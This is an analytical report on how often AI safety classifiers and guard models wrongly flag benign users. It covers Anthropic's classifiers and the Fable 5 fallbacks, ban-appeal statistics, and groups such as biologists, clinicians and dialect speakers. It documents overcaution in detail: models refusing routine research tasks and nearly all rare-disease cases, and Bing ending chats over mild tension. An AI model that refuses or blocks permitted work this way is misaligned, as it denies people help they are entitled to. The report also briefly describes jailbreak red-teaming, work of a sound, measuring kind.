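The small 2023 model scored 0.72. The existing detectors in *PGuard*, several of them much larger and more recent, scored between 0.61 and 0.75. The fifteen guards in Oblakov and colleagues' main comparison scored between 0.18 and 0.61. Differences in testing methods account for part of the gap between the two papers, since the same guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, scored 0.64 in the first and 0.58 in the second.

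The small model was trained on messages from the same collection as the test data, labelled by the same people. The newer guards apply different definitions of harm, so some of their disagreements with the labels may be justified. The comparison therefore doesn't show that detectors have failed to improve since 2023.

F1 also combines misses and false alarms in one number, so two guards with the same score can differ widely in how often they flag innocent users. The two kinds of error can be separated for Oblakov and colleagues' own guard. It had an F1 of 0.51 and caught 42% of the toxic prompts, which means that more than a third of its flags were wrong.

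## What do companies' own figures show about live services?

A company can measure a detector on its own users' conversations, which avoids the mismatch between test prompts and real traffic. But the company doesn't know which of those conversations were benign. Companies therefore tend to publish how often a safeguard triggers or how many accounts they ban, neither of which is a false-positive rate (FPR). Most of the figures in this section come from Anthropic.

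### Refusals by the Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compared how often Claude refused with and without Anthropic's first-generation classifiers in 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement of the paper that this increase wasn't statistically significant.

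Later descriptions of the 0.38% figure are less precise. Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate on production traffic, but a refusal rate would also include everything Claude refuses without a classifier. Anthropic's post about the second generation calls it an increase on "harmless queries", but the conversations were a random sample, so some of them may have been harmful.

The system with the 0.38% rate screened only for chemical weapons information. Sharma and colleagues also built a version that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which had an FPR of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. Their earlier prototype refused about 44%. In both cases they seem to have counted every refusal of real traffic as a false positive.

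People attacked the prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly every forbidden question. No single system achieved both this result and the 0.38%, so it would be a mistake to quote them together. When Anthropic opened a version covering chemical-weapons questions to the public for a week in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

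Cunningham and colleagues tested the second-generation classifiers in a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A shadow deployment scores real traffic and records what the system would have blocked, but users still get their answers. The classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 1 in 2,000.

This method protects users from an untested filter. It also keeps retries out of the count, since people who are never blocked have no reason to reword a request and send it again. But innocent users have no block to complain about, and attackers get no feedback that would help them adapt. The rate could change in either direction once the filter starts blocking.

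| System | Weapons covered | Published rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | All four types | about 44% | 440,000 |
| 2025 improved version | All four types | about 1.74% | 17,400 |
| 2025 chemical version | Chemical only | 0.38 points more than Claude alone | 3,800 extra |
| First generation, as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it | All four types | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | All four types | 0.038% | 380 |
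| Two-stage classifier without a probe | All four types | 0.036% | 360 |
| Final 2026 system | All four types | 0.050% | 500 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which would be a fall of 87%. However, they measured 0.073% for a first-generation system themselves, and the fall from that figure is just under a third. Two of their intermediate designs flagged fewer requests than the final one, but the final one needed much less computing power and attackers found fewer serious weaknesses in it.

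Much of the apparent improvement probably came from stricter limits on refusals. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that allowed a false positive rate of up to 5% on single-message conversations from WildChat. Cunningham and colleagues set the rebuilt first-generation system to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. It then refused 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic, so the threshold set on public chats led to slightly fewer refusals for real users than intended. The thresholds Tehabsim and colleagues took from curated instructions had the opposite effect.

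### How far is a flag rate from a false-positive rate?

A flag rate counts correct and incorrect flags together, so the FPR behind the 0.05% depends on how common attacks are. With an assumed detection rate of 90%, the possibilities include:

| Share of attacks | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 0.05% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 410 | 0.041% | 18% |
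| 1 in 2,500 | 360 | 140 | 0.014% | 72% |

An innocent request therefore had at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being flagged, but the flag rate doesn't show what share of the flags were correct. Measuring that share, called precision, requires someone to read a sample of the flagged requests. Cunningham and colleagues give the flag rate from their shadow deployment but not the precision.

That upper limit is also an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, so a chemist's risk could be many times higher than 1 in 2,000.

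### How often do Claude Fable 5's safeguards trigger?

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has much broader safeguards, covering hacking, biology and chemistry among other subjects. A flag usually leads to what Anthropic calls a fallback, a switch to a weaker model. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That rate is per session, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of requests. If a session had 20 requests and flags were independent, flagging 0.05% of requests would affect 1% of sessions, and flagging 0.26% would affect 5%. On those assumptions, Fable 5's classifiers could be flagging requests at up to five times the rate of the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers.

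Many of these flags are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it expects them to be benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A more accurate classifier would remove these false positives only if Anthropic also chose to narrow the margin.

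Anthropic's rules also affect which blocks it would count as mistakes. In describing its cybersecurity safeguards, the company lists debugging, log analysis and security training as benign, and says that any block there is likely to be a false positive. It deliberately blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), though it accepts that security professionals do this every day. Anthropic would therefore count a block on a tester with a signed contract as correct, even though the tester has done nothing wrong.

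Independent benchmark results suggest that demanding work triggers the safeguards more often than the average session. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself in a test called Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Claude Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple weighted average, the safeguards affected about 15% of the tasks, at least three times the share of sessions in Anthropic's launch figure.

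The same article reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. If blocked questions were marked wrong and account for the whole fall, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions. Exam questions in biology and chemistry are close to the worst case for these classifiers, so this figure is a poor guide to how often they block people who use Fable 5 to write e-mails, though it may be a fair one for a science student revising for finals.

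The launch figure soon went out of date. The day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make a previously hidden safeguard against frontier AI development visible to users. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Complaints would have been a poor measure of this safeguard's errors while it was hidden, because people can't report a wrong block they don't know about.

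At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier to stop a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* points out that the classifiers run on Anthropic's servers and can change while the model stays the same, so any measured false-positive rate applies only to the date of the test.

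In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology queries at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The effect on all fallbacks depends on how many of them involved biology. The total would fall by about 34% if biology had caused 40% of fallbacks, and by about 68% if it had caused 80%.

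The 85% drop in fallbacks also roughly indicates the original classifier's precision. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. If that is right, nearly all the eliminated fallbacks were probably unnecessary, and no more than about 15% of the original ones were correct even by Anthropic's own standard. Some of the remaining 15% are also false positives, because the new classifier keeps a safety margin and still triggers on requests from legitimate virologists and toxicologists.

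Launching with the broad classifier may still have been reasonable. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, and a fallback inconveniences the user so little that even a precision of 15% can be acceptable.

Anthropic later chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, but allowed it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. On its help page, which now also covers Fable 5.2, Anthropic still promises fewer false positives "than there are today".

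### Bans, appeals and overturns

Anthropic also publishes account figures every six months on its Transparency Hub. The counts in this table come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
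| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but overturns rose about 25-fold. The published totals don't show why. A larger share of the people Anthropic banned may have been innocent, or its reviewers may have become more generous. The kinds of bans may also have changed. A user whom Anthropic wrongly places in an unsupported country can perhaps prove the mistake more easily than someone whose messages looked suspicious.

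The first two editions mention only violations of the Usage Policy. The later two add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, so part of the growth could come from counting more kinds of bans. The figures also count accounts rather than people, so one spammer with a thousand accounts could add a thousand bans.

The Hub doesn't divide bans by reason. It has a separate count only for reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation, of which there were 15,079 in the first half of 2026. Even if each report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up 0.13% of the total. Jailbreak attempts could account for most of the remaining bans or hardly any of them.

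### Why neither percentage is an error rate

If reviewers always decided correctly, 0.37% would be the share of bans that were wrongful if every wrongly banned user appealed, and 10.6% would be the share if the users who appealed were a random sample of everyone banned. Both assumptions about who appeals are unrealistic. Some innocent people give up or open another account, and some guilty ones appeal because they have nothing to lose.

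If reviewers never reinstate someone who deserved the ban, then

wrongful bans = overturns / (share of wronged users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

The 42,000 overturns are compatible with very different numbers of mistakes:

| Wronged users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.92% |
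| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The last row assumes that innocent users appeal no more often than banned users in general. They have a better case, so they probably appeal more often, which would put the true share below 10.6%. Any mistaken bans that reviewers miss would raise it again. Reviewers may also reinstate some real violators, in which case even 42,000 could be too high.

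These percentages are not FPRs either, because they are shares of banned accounts. Calculating an FPR also requires the number of innocent accounts. With a hypothetical 100 million innocent accounts, 42,000 wrongful bans would be an FPR of 0.042%, and 1.2 million would be 1.2%.

### What a random audit would have to report

Anthropic could settle most of this by taking a random sample of its bans, including those nobody appealed, and having reviewers judge each one again from the full evidence. Mixing in some accounts it never banned would stop the reviewers from assuming guilt.

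A random sample of 1,000 bans would be enough for a rough estimate. If reviewers found 10 wrongful bans in that sample, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% uncertainty interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. Out of 11.4 million bans, that would be roughly 60,000 to 210,000 accounts. Finding 100 in 10,000 would narrow the range to about 94,000 to 139,000. If reviewers found none in 1,000, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 34,000 accounts.

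One random sample of all bans could still include few users banned for jailbreaking or abuse. If 95% of bans were for spam or unsupported regions, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 50 bans for misuse. The audit would need a separate sample for each ban reason, with separate results for jailbreaking and abuse.

It would also have to measure the reviewers' own mistakes. Suppose 1% of bans are wrongful, reviewers recognise 80% of those, and they wrongly clear 1% of the justified bans. They would then report that 1.79% of bans were wrongful, and more than half of these findings would be their own errors. The base-rate problem affects auditors as much as detectors. If the auditors know both of their error rates, from cases with known answers, they can correct the result:

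true share = (reported share − share of justified bans cleared) / (share of wrongful bans recognised − share of justified bans cleared)

In the example this is (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), which gives the correct 1%.

A useful report would therefore state the sample size, the number of wrongful bans for each ban reason, the uncertainty in the results and the reviewers' error rates. It should separately list cases that reviewers can't settle, such as possible authorised testing, because classifying those bans as correct or wrongful could shift the result by more than the sampling error. If it also gave the number of active accounts, readers could estimate a false positive rate. The Transparency Hub includes neither such an audit nor the number of active accounts.

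Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days and says it does so partly to identify and reduce false positives. It therefore already has blocked requests that it could audit.

### Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on their moderation in the EU. The standard form's section on automated moderation has fields for precision and recall (the detection rate). A precision figure for account bans would be close to what the audit would measure, but limits in the chatbot companies' reports make such figures hard to use.

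OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to interpret the data that the company publishes in separate spreadsheets. The data cover ChatGPT, its search feature, custom versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so a user who only received a warning can appear in the same column as one who lost access for a month. It also counts each action separately when one piece of content leads to several. The ratio of successful complaints to suspensions is therefore not comparable with Anthropic's overturns per ban.

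Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only those parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law. It includes web links that an outside search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction, as well as action against accounts. An error rate for blocked links would not measure how often accounts are wrongly banned. The company also says the standard form doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

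Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers services that the EU has designated as very large platforms or search engines. A low error rate for removing videos or shopping listings would not be evidence of how well a detector works on private conversations with a chatbot.

Complaint figures under the DSA have the same weakness as Anthropic's appeal figures, since they include only people who complained. The precision field could avoid this if a company filled it in from a random sample of its decisions and reported chatbot accounts separately.

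## Which benign users are flagged most often?

The company figures above don't separate users by profession, dialect or language. The evidence on who gets wrongly flagged comes from researchers' tests, which measure rates, and from users' complaints, which show that an error happened but not how often. Recent chatbot tests found the highest rates for biology and medicine. There seems to be no direct study of some groups, such as autistic people.

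### Biologists

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks adapted from published papers. One asked for short proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, the kind of work that leads to antivenoms. The study tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and they refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks. The agents also received 46 tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that could be identified as a toxin by inspecting the attached file. They refused between 1% and 62% of these, and nearly every combination refused more of the routine tasks than of the dangerous ones.

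Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which acted before the model reasoned about the task. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to words such as "pathogen", which were common in the routine tasks. The writers of the dangerous tasks avoided such words and put the hazard in the data.

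Some of these refusals may have been defensible, because the routine tasks often involved toxins or viruses. Wintermute and colleagues say that even an ideal agent might refuse a few. Biologists who ask simpler questions probably have less trouble. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of benign biology questions.

Anthropic wrote that when it launched Claude Fable 5, it knew the biology safeguards would produce "a high number of false positives" and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. For its earlier weapons classifiers, there is only a remark by Cunningham and colleagues that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. They give no rate for those requests.

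The complaints are harder to interpret. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion is without switching to a weaker model. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, found that the filter triggered at the start of nearly every session, including one in which the only input was "hello!". The greeting alone can't be the cause, or the filter would block almost everyone. One guess is that something else attached to the requests, such as stored instructions, triggered it.

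### Clinicians and medical students

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals separately from wrong answers on standard medical tests.

| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing rare diseases (RareBench) | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| Images of diseased tissue (PathVQA) | 171 | 41.5% |
| Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
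| US licensing exam (MedQA) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Specialist exams, text (MedXpertQA) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Specialist exams, images (MedXpertQA) | 400 | 8.0% |

On the text tests, GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions. On the licensing exam, the first part, which covers basic science, accounted for 92.3% of Fable 5's refusals but only 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered. A student revising pharmacology would therefore trigger the filter more often than a doctor asking how to treat a patient.

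The rare-disease result doesn't fit that pattern, because those questions are just lists of a patient's symptoms. Okonkwo and colleagues resubmitted the 1,115 refused cases without the opening words about assisting a specialist physician, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011. It refused 99.7% of the cases from one collection, where many involved inherited metabolic disorders in children, and 48.8% from another, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper gives these as rates for the original wording, but they match the total for the second attempt.) Of three Marfan syndrome cases in the same collection, it answered two and refused one. Okonkwo and colleagues found no single explanation for the refusals.

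In this test, a refused question never went to a weaker model, so a hospital that builds its own tool on Fable 5 might get no answer. The study predates Anthropic's August update, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. If refusals on the licensing exam fell by the same proportion, the rate would now be about 2.6%, but the study doesn't show whether they did.

Medical students who practise on simulated patients can be flagged because of their tone. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for 2-Sigma, a platform on which a chatbot plays the patient. The detector first rates each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction. A second classifier uses these ratings to predict whether the message is a jailbreak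 attempt, which on this platform includes taking the conversation off task.

They tried seven versions of the second classifier on 281 messages from 11 conversations. Their figures imply that 220 of the messages were benign, and that the versions wrongly flagged between 17 of them (7.7%) and 32 (14.5%). Nguyen and colleagues then read the mistakes that at least four versions shared, and found several kinds:

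- unfinished or mistyped messages, such as "Jimmy you have any kind"
- theatrical role-play, such as a student describing how they walk into the room
- casual replies, such as "You and me both, brother!"
- messages that joke about a lawyer before returning to the examination
- short kind remarks, such as "Good for you."

A friendly doctor might say several of these things. When human ratings of the four qualities replaced the automatic ones, the most accurate version's false positives fell only from 17 to 14, though another version's fell from 22 to 10. So misjudged tone explains some of the errors. In others, the student really was being casual or off topic, and the detector wrongly treated that as evidence of an attack. With only 11 conversations, a few chatty students could account for much of the total.

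### Security testers, moderators and safety researchers

Kramár and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of harmless security questions and 0.3% of ordinary prompts. This is the closest measurement for security testers, since no study here examines their own work conversations. Testers who ask for a working attack on a client's system are presumably flagged more often, because Anthropic blocks such requests on purpose.

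Programmers can also trigger filters unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that encoded text, hexadecimal strings and git commit hashes (the long codes that identify versions of a program) can trigger the filters for weapons of mass destruction, because they resemble attempts to disguise a request. Long instructions with many conditions can have the same effect. The page gives no rates, but many programmers handle this kind of text every day.

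Moderators may be flagged because they have to quote abuse to ask about it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested guard models on "counter-speech", messages that quote or mention a hateful statement to condemn it. The smallest version of Qwen3Guard flagged 64% to 66% of these harmless messages. A moderator who pastes in a comment and asks whether it breaks the rules is doing something similar. But Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots rather than hate speech, and the test sentences were written to be difficult.

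There is also no study of safety researchers who quote attacks. In *BELLS-O*, specialised jailbreak detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, and a researcher who pastes in a template to ask how it works would probably be flagged at a similar rate. Researchers also complained about Fable 5's restrictions on AI development work. Fortune reported that the critics included AI safety experts who are usually sympathetic to Anthropic, and that the company apologised for hiding the restrictions. The number of harmless requests affected is unknown.

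### Dialects and reclaimed slurs

Early evidence on dialect comes from detectors built for social media. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among tweets not labelled offensive, the classifier wrongly called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English and 17.9% overall. A classifier trained on a second collection wrongly called 26.0% of the tweets in African American English abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

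A small change in wording can sharply raise a toxicity score. The toxicity classifier Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, at 95%.

The dialect labels are approximate because they came from a model that detects typical words. But Sap and colleagues also examined tweets by people who had stated their race, and the first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive.

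Newer tests suggest that the problem now depends heavily on the detector. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless requests for images in five dialects. They then ran the originals and the rewrites through three text filters. These are the resulting false-positive rates:

| English variety | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
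| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% |

One request was for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. NSFW-T scored the standard version 0.07 and the African American version 0.69, above its threshold of 0.5.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were only reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until an embedding model placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos hardly changed NSFW-T's FPR, so it was reacting to the dialects themselves. Typos alone raised LatentGuard's FPR by 3.1 percentage points, which is most of the 4.3-point rise for African American English.

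OpenAI's filter treated harmless prompts in every dialect alike, but it rarely flagged anything and caught only 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English. A language model also wrote the dialect versions, and its Chicano English may be a caricature. By contrast, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that chatbots themselves refused less often when a prompt was in dialect and more often when users stated their identity outright.

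Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way, are a more consistent problem. *HateCheck*, a 2021 set of test sentences by Röttger and colleagues, includes harmless uses of these words, and the four systems they tested wrongly flagged about 60% to 82% of them. Sabadin and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 52% in their test. They also cite a 2021 Twitter study in which many prominent drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often insult one another affectionately, and the classifier scored this as hostility.

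### Other languages and mixed scripts

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared refusals of harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. In all 20 comparisons, models refused more often in the Indian language than in English, where they refused 1.5% to 2.8% of prompts. A hint that the conversation was a test raised refusals in each of the four Indian languages but had no detectable effect in English.

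Some of these refusals may have little to do with safety. *IndicJR* (2026) reviewed 100 replies to harmless tasks in South Asian languages and found refusals that wrongly claimed the user had supplied no text. The refusals were concentrated in certain combinations of model and language, so a user could avoid many of them by switching models.

The evidence on guard models is weaker. Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models on harmless sentences that resembled hate speech, in 11 languages. PolyGuard flagged the Arabic sentences most often, at 69.0%, but its lowest rate for any language was 56.7%, and a gap that large could easily arise by chance.

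A low FPR can also mean that a detector handles a language poorly. All three guard models had their lowest FPRs on the Hindi sentences, which were written in Latin letters, as Hindi often is online. But they also missed 40% to 77% of the veiled hate in Hindi, more than in any other language. Comparing FPRs alone would wrongly suggest that the detectors serve Hindi speakers best.

### Second-language English and autistic users

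None of these studies tested English written by people with another first language. One clue is that typos roughly doubled LatentGuard's FPR in Kim and colleagues' experiment, though they left NSFW-T's unchanged. Another is the student who typed "Jimmy you have any kind". But learners' English differs from random typos, and fluent writers make typos too.

We can only guess how often autistic users are flagged. Some write long, very precise instructions, return often to one subject, or repeat a question in almost the same words after a refusal. Some detectors described earlier can treat each of these habits as suspicious. But autistic people differ widely, and many write formally and politely, which would lower their scores on a toxicity classifier. Only a test on autistic users' own messages could show which effect is larger.

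### Fiction writers, angry customers and people in distress

Fiction misleads detectors through its invented scenarios. More than half of the attempted jailbreaks that Giarrusso and colleagues collected used role-play or fiction, so a detector trained on similar attacks is likely to treat "you are a smuggler" as suspicious in itself. Oblakov and colleagues' guard model wrongly flagged 56.3% of harmless role-play replies, but those replies came from jailbreak attempts, so the rate for ordinary novelists' chats could be much lower.

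Angry customers are flagged for swearing, and the risk depends on the type of detector. Only 9 of the 78 profanity flags that Zeng and colleagues checked were correct under their strict rule. By contrast, the four systems tested on *HateCheck* handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. A word list is therefore more likely than a well-trained classifier to flag a customer who types "this is the third fucking time".

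People in distress use words about violence and self-harm to describe their own situations. "I keep thinking about pills" shares key words with a request for a self-harm method, and a woman who asks for advice about her partner's threats may paste them in word for word. None of the studies here measured how often detectors flag such messages. A flag may be right if it leads the service to show a crisis line, but it is a false positive if it counts as a violation on the user's account.

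### Why the same cues keep misleading detectors

Nearly all these cases occur because a detector learns whatever features help it predict its training labels, including features that merely tend to accompany harm.

Suppose annotators labelled as harmful 700 of the 1,000 training messages that contain a certain dialect word and 1,000 of the 10,000 that don't. The odds of a harmful label are 7 to 3 with the word and 1 to 9 without it, so the word multiplies the odds by 21. If the detector learns that factor, a harmless message that would otherwise score 10% scores 70% when it contains the word. The same applies to "toxin", encoded text and role-play if they are more common in harmful training examples than in harmless ones.

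Annotators can strengthen a misleading correlation between dialect and offensiveness. Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. They said yes to 42.5% of the tweets when given no further information, and to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect. A detector trained on the first set of answers would learn to repeat some of the annotators' misunderstandings as well as to detect real offence.

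Kim and colleagues' experiments support the explanation. When they trained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on standard English alone, its FPR on the five dialects differed from its FPR on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When just 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the average difference was about 0.1 points. The *HateCheck* results are also consistent with it, because harmless swearing is common in ordinary text and friendly uses of slurs are rare.

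Sabadin and colleagues go further, arguing that detectors should judge what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, instead of which words it contains. All three work for or advise a company that develops such detectors, so they have a commercial interest in this view. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether this approach would treat languages more equally, but their results do show that the guard models had trouble separating veiled hate from harmless sentences that resembled it. The explanation from surface features also doesn't make clear why Fable 5 refused lists of symptoms.

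### How an average hides a group

The overall FPR is a weighted average of the groups' rates:

overall FPR = Σ (group's share of benign messages × group's FPR)

Suppose a million benign users send one message each. A group that makes up 2% of them, perhaps people who work in biology or security, has an FPR of 5%, and everyone else has an FPR of 0.02%.

| | Benign messages | FPR | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
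| The group | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 0.02% | 196 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 1,196 |

The company could truthfully report an FPR of about 0.1%, even though members of the group are 250 times as likely as other users to be falsely flagged and receive 84% of all false flags. If they send many messages, the same people will also be falsely flagged repeatedly.

A group's false positive rate can be at most the overall rate divided by the group's share of requests. With Anthropic's overall rate of 0.05%, the limit is 5% for a group that sends 1% of requests and 50% for a group that sends 0.1%. Small professions could have very high false positive rates without visibly affecting the published figure.

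Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. Sap and colleagues' first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), even though its FPR was about five times as high on African American English. Given these figures, annotators must have labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets in the test offensive. A classifier that flagged every African American English tweet would therefore have been at least 87% accurate on them, with an FPR of 100%.

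Testers can find the problem with little data if they know which group to sample. In the example, 200 benign messages from the affected group would produce about 10 false flags, enough to show that the group's FPR is probably between 3% and 9%. A random sample of 200 benign messages from the whole service would include about four from the group and would have a 79% chance of containing no false flags.

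Testers who compare many groups also need to allow for chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if ten groups all have a true error rate of 10% and testers check 100 messages from each, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically differ by about 9 percentage points.

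## When does a chatbot end a conversation, and what if it is wrong?

A service can end a conversation in two ways. Software outside the chatbot can apply a rule, as Conf-Guard does when its running score crosses a threshold. Or the developer can give the chatbot a function that closes the conversation and let the model decide when to use it.

An operator can calibrate a separate rule for ending conversations, but a model that can end them itself usually has no threshold to adjust. If it ends too many harmless conversations, the operator has to reword its instructions or retrain it, then measure again.

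### An early case: Bing in 2023

Microsoft's Bing chatbot seems to have used both methods. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reports that an automated classifier could end a Bing conversation. In April 2023, a user posted what were supposedly the chatbot's hidden instructions, which included ending the conversation if there was any "confrontation, stress, or tension" with the user.

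Under that instruction, it doesn't matter who is at fault. Twice pointing out a real mistake counts as a confrontation, as does insulting the chatbot. People complained that Bing ended conversations too often, and one started a forum thread about it happening "for no freaking reason". Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial replies. A company with that aim loses little by ending a harmless chat.

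### Anthropic's feature of August 2025

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. According to Anthropic, Claude may do this as a last resort against persistent abuse or harmful requests, or when a user explicitly asks it to end the chat.

Claude is not supposed to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. As Ensign and colleagues describe them, the instructions that came with the tool are broader. Under them, Claude must not end a conversation in any case of potential self-harm or mental health crisis, and it must give an explicit warning before ending any other conversation.

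Ending a conversation doesn't affect the user's other conversations. The user can still start a new chat or branch off from an earlier message. Anthropic allows branching so that people don't lose long conversations. Users can also report a surprising ending through the feedback buttons.

The exception for people at risk can conflict with the feature's purpose. In pre-release testing, requests for information that could enable terrorism were among those Claude avoided most strongly. Someone who keeps asking how to carry out an attack is a persistently harmful user, but may also be about to hurt people, in which case Claude should keep talking. Ensign and colleagues found that other models sometimes keep talking in such cases. Their clearest examples of a model refusing a request but staying in the conversation involved immediate danger to others, such as a user who had put a bomb in a crowded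 building. They suggest that the model stays because it might talk the user out of causing harm.

### The cruelty rule of November 2026

On October 8, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the rule against "sustained and needless" cruelty to its models. The rule does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research. For example, users may still swear at a chatbot that has just broken their software or write a torture scene, according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026).

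Anthropic still responds to such cruelty mainly by ending the conversation, both on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, its programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, points out that the clause doesn't mention bans. But the policy's general terms let Anthropic suspend accounts for any violation, so some users could also lose access to their accounts.

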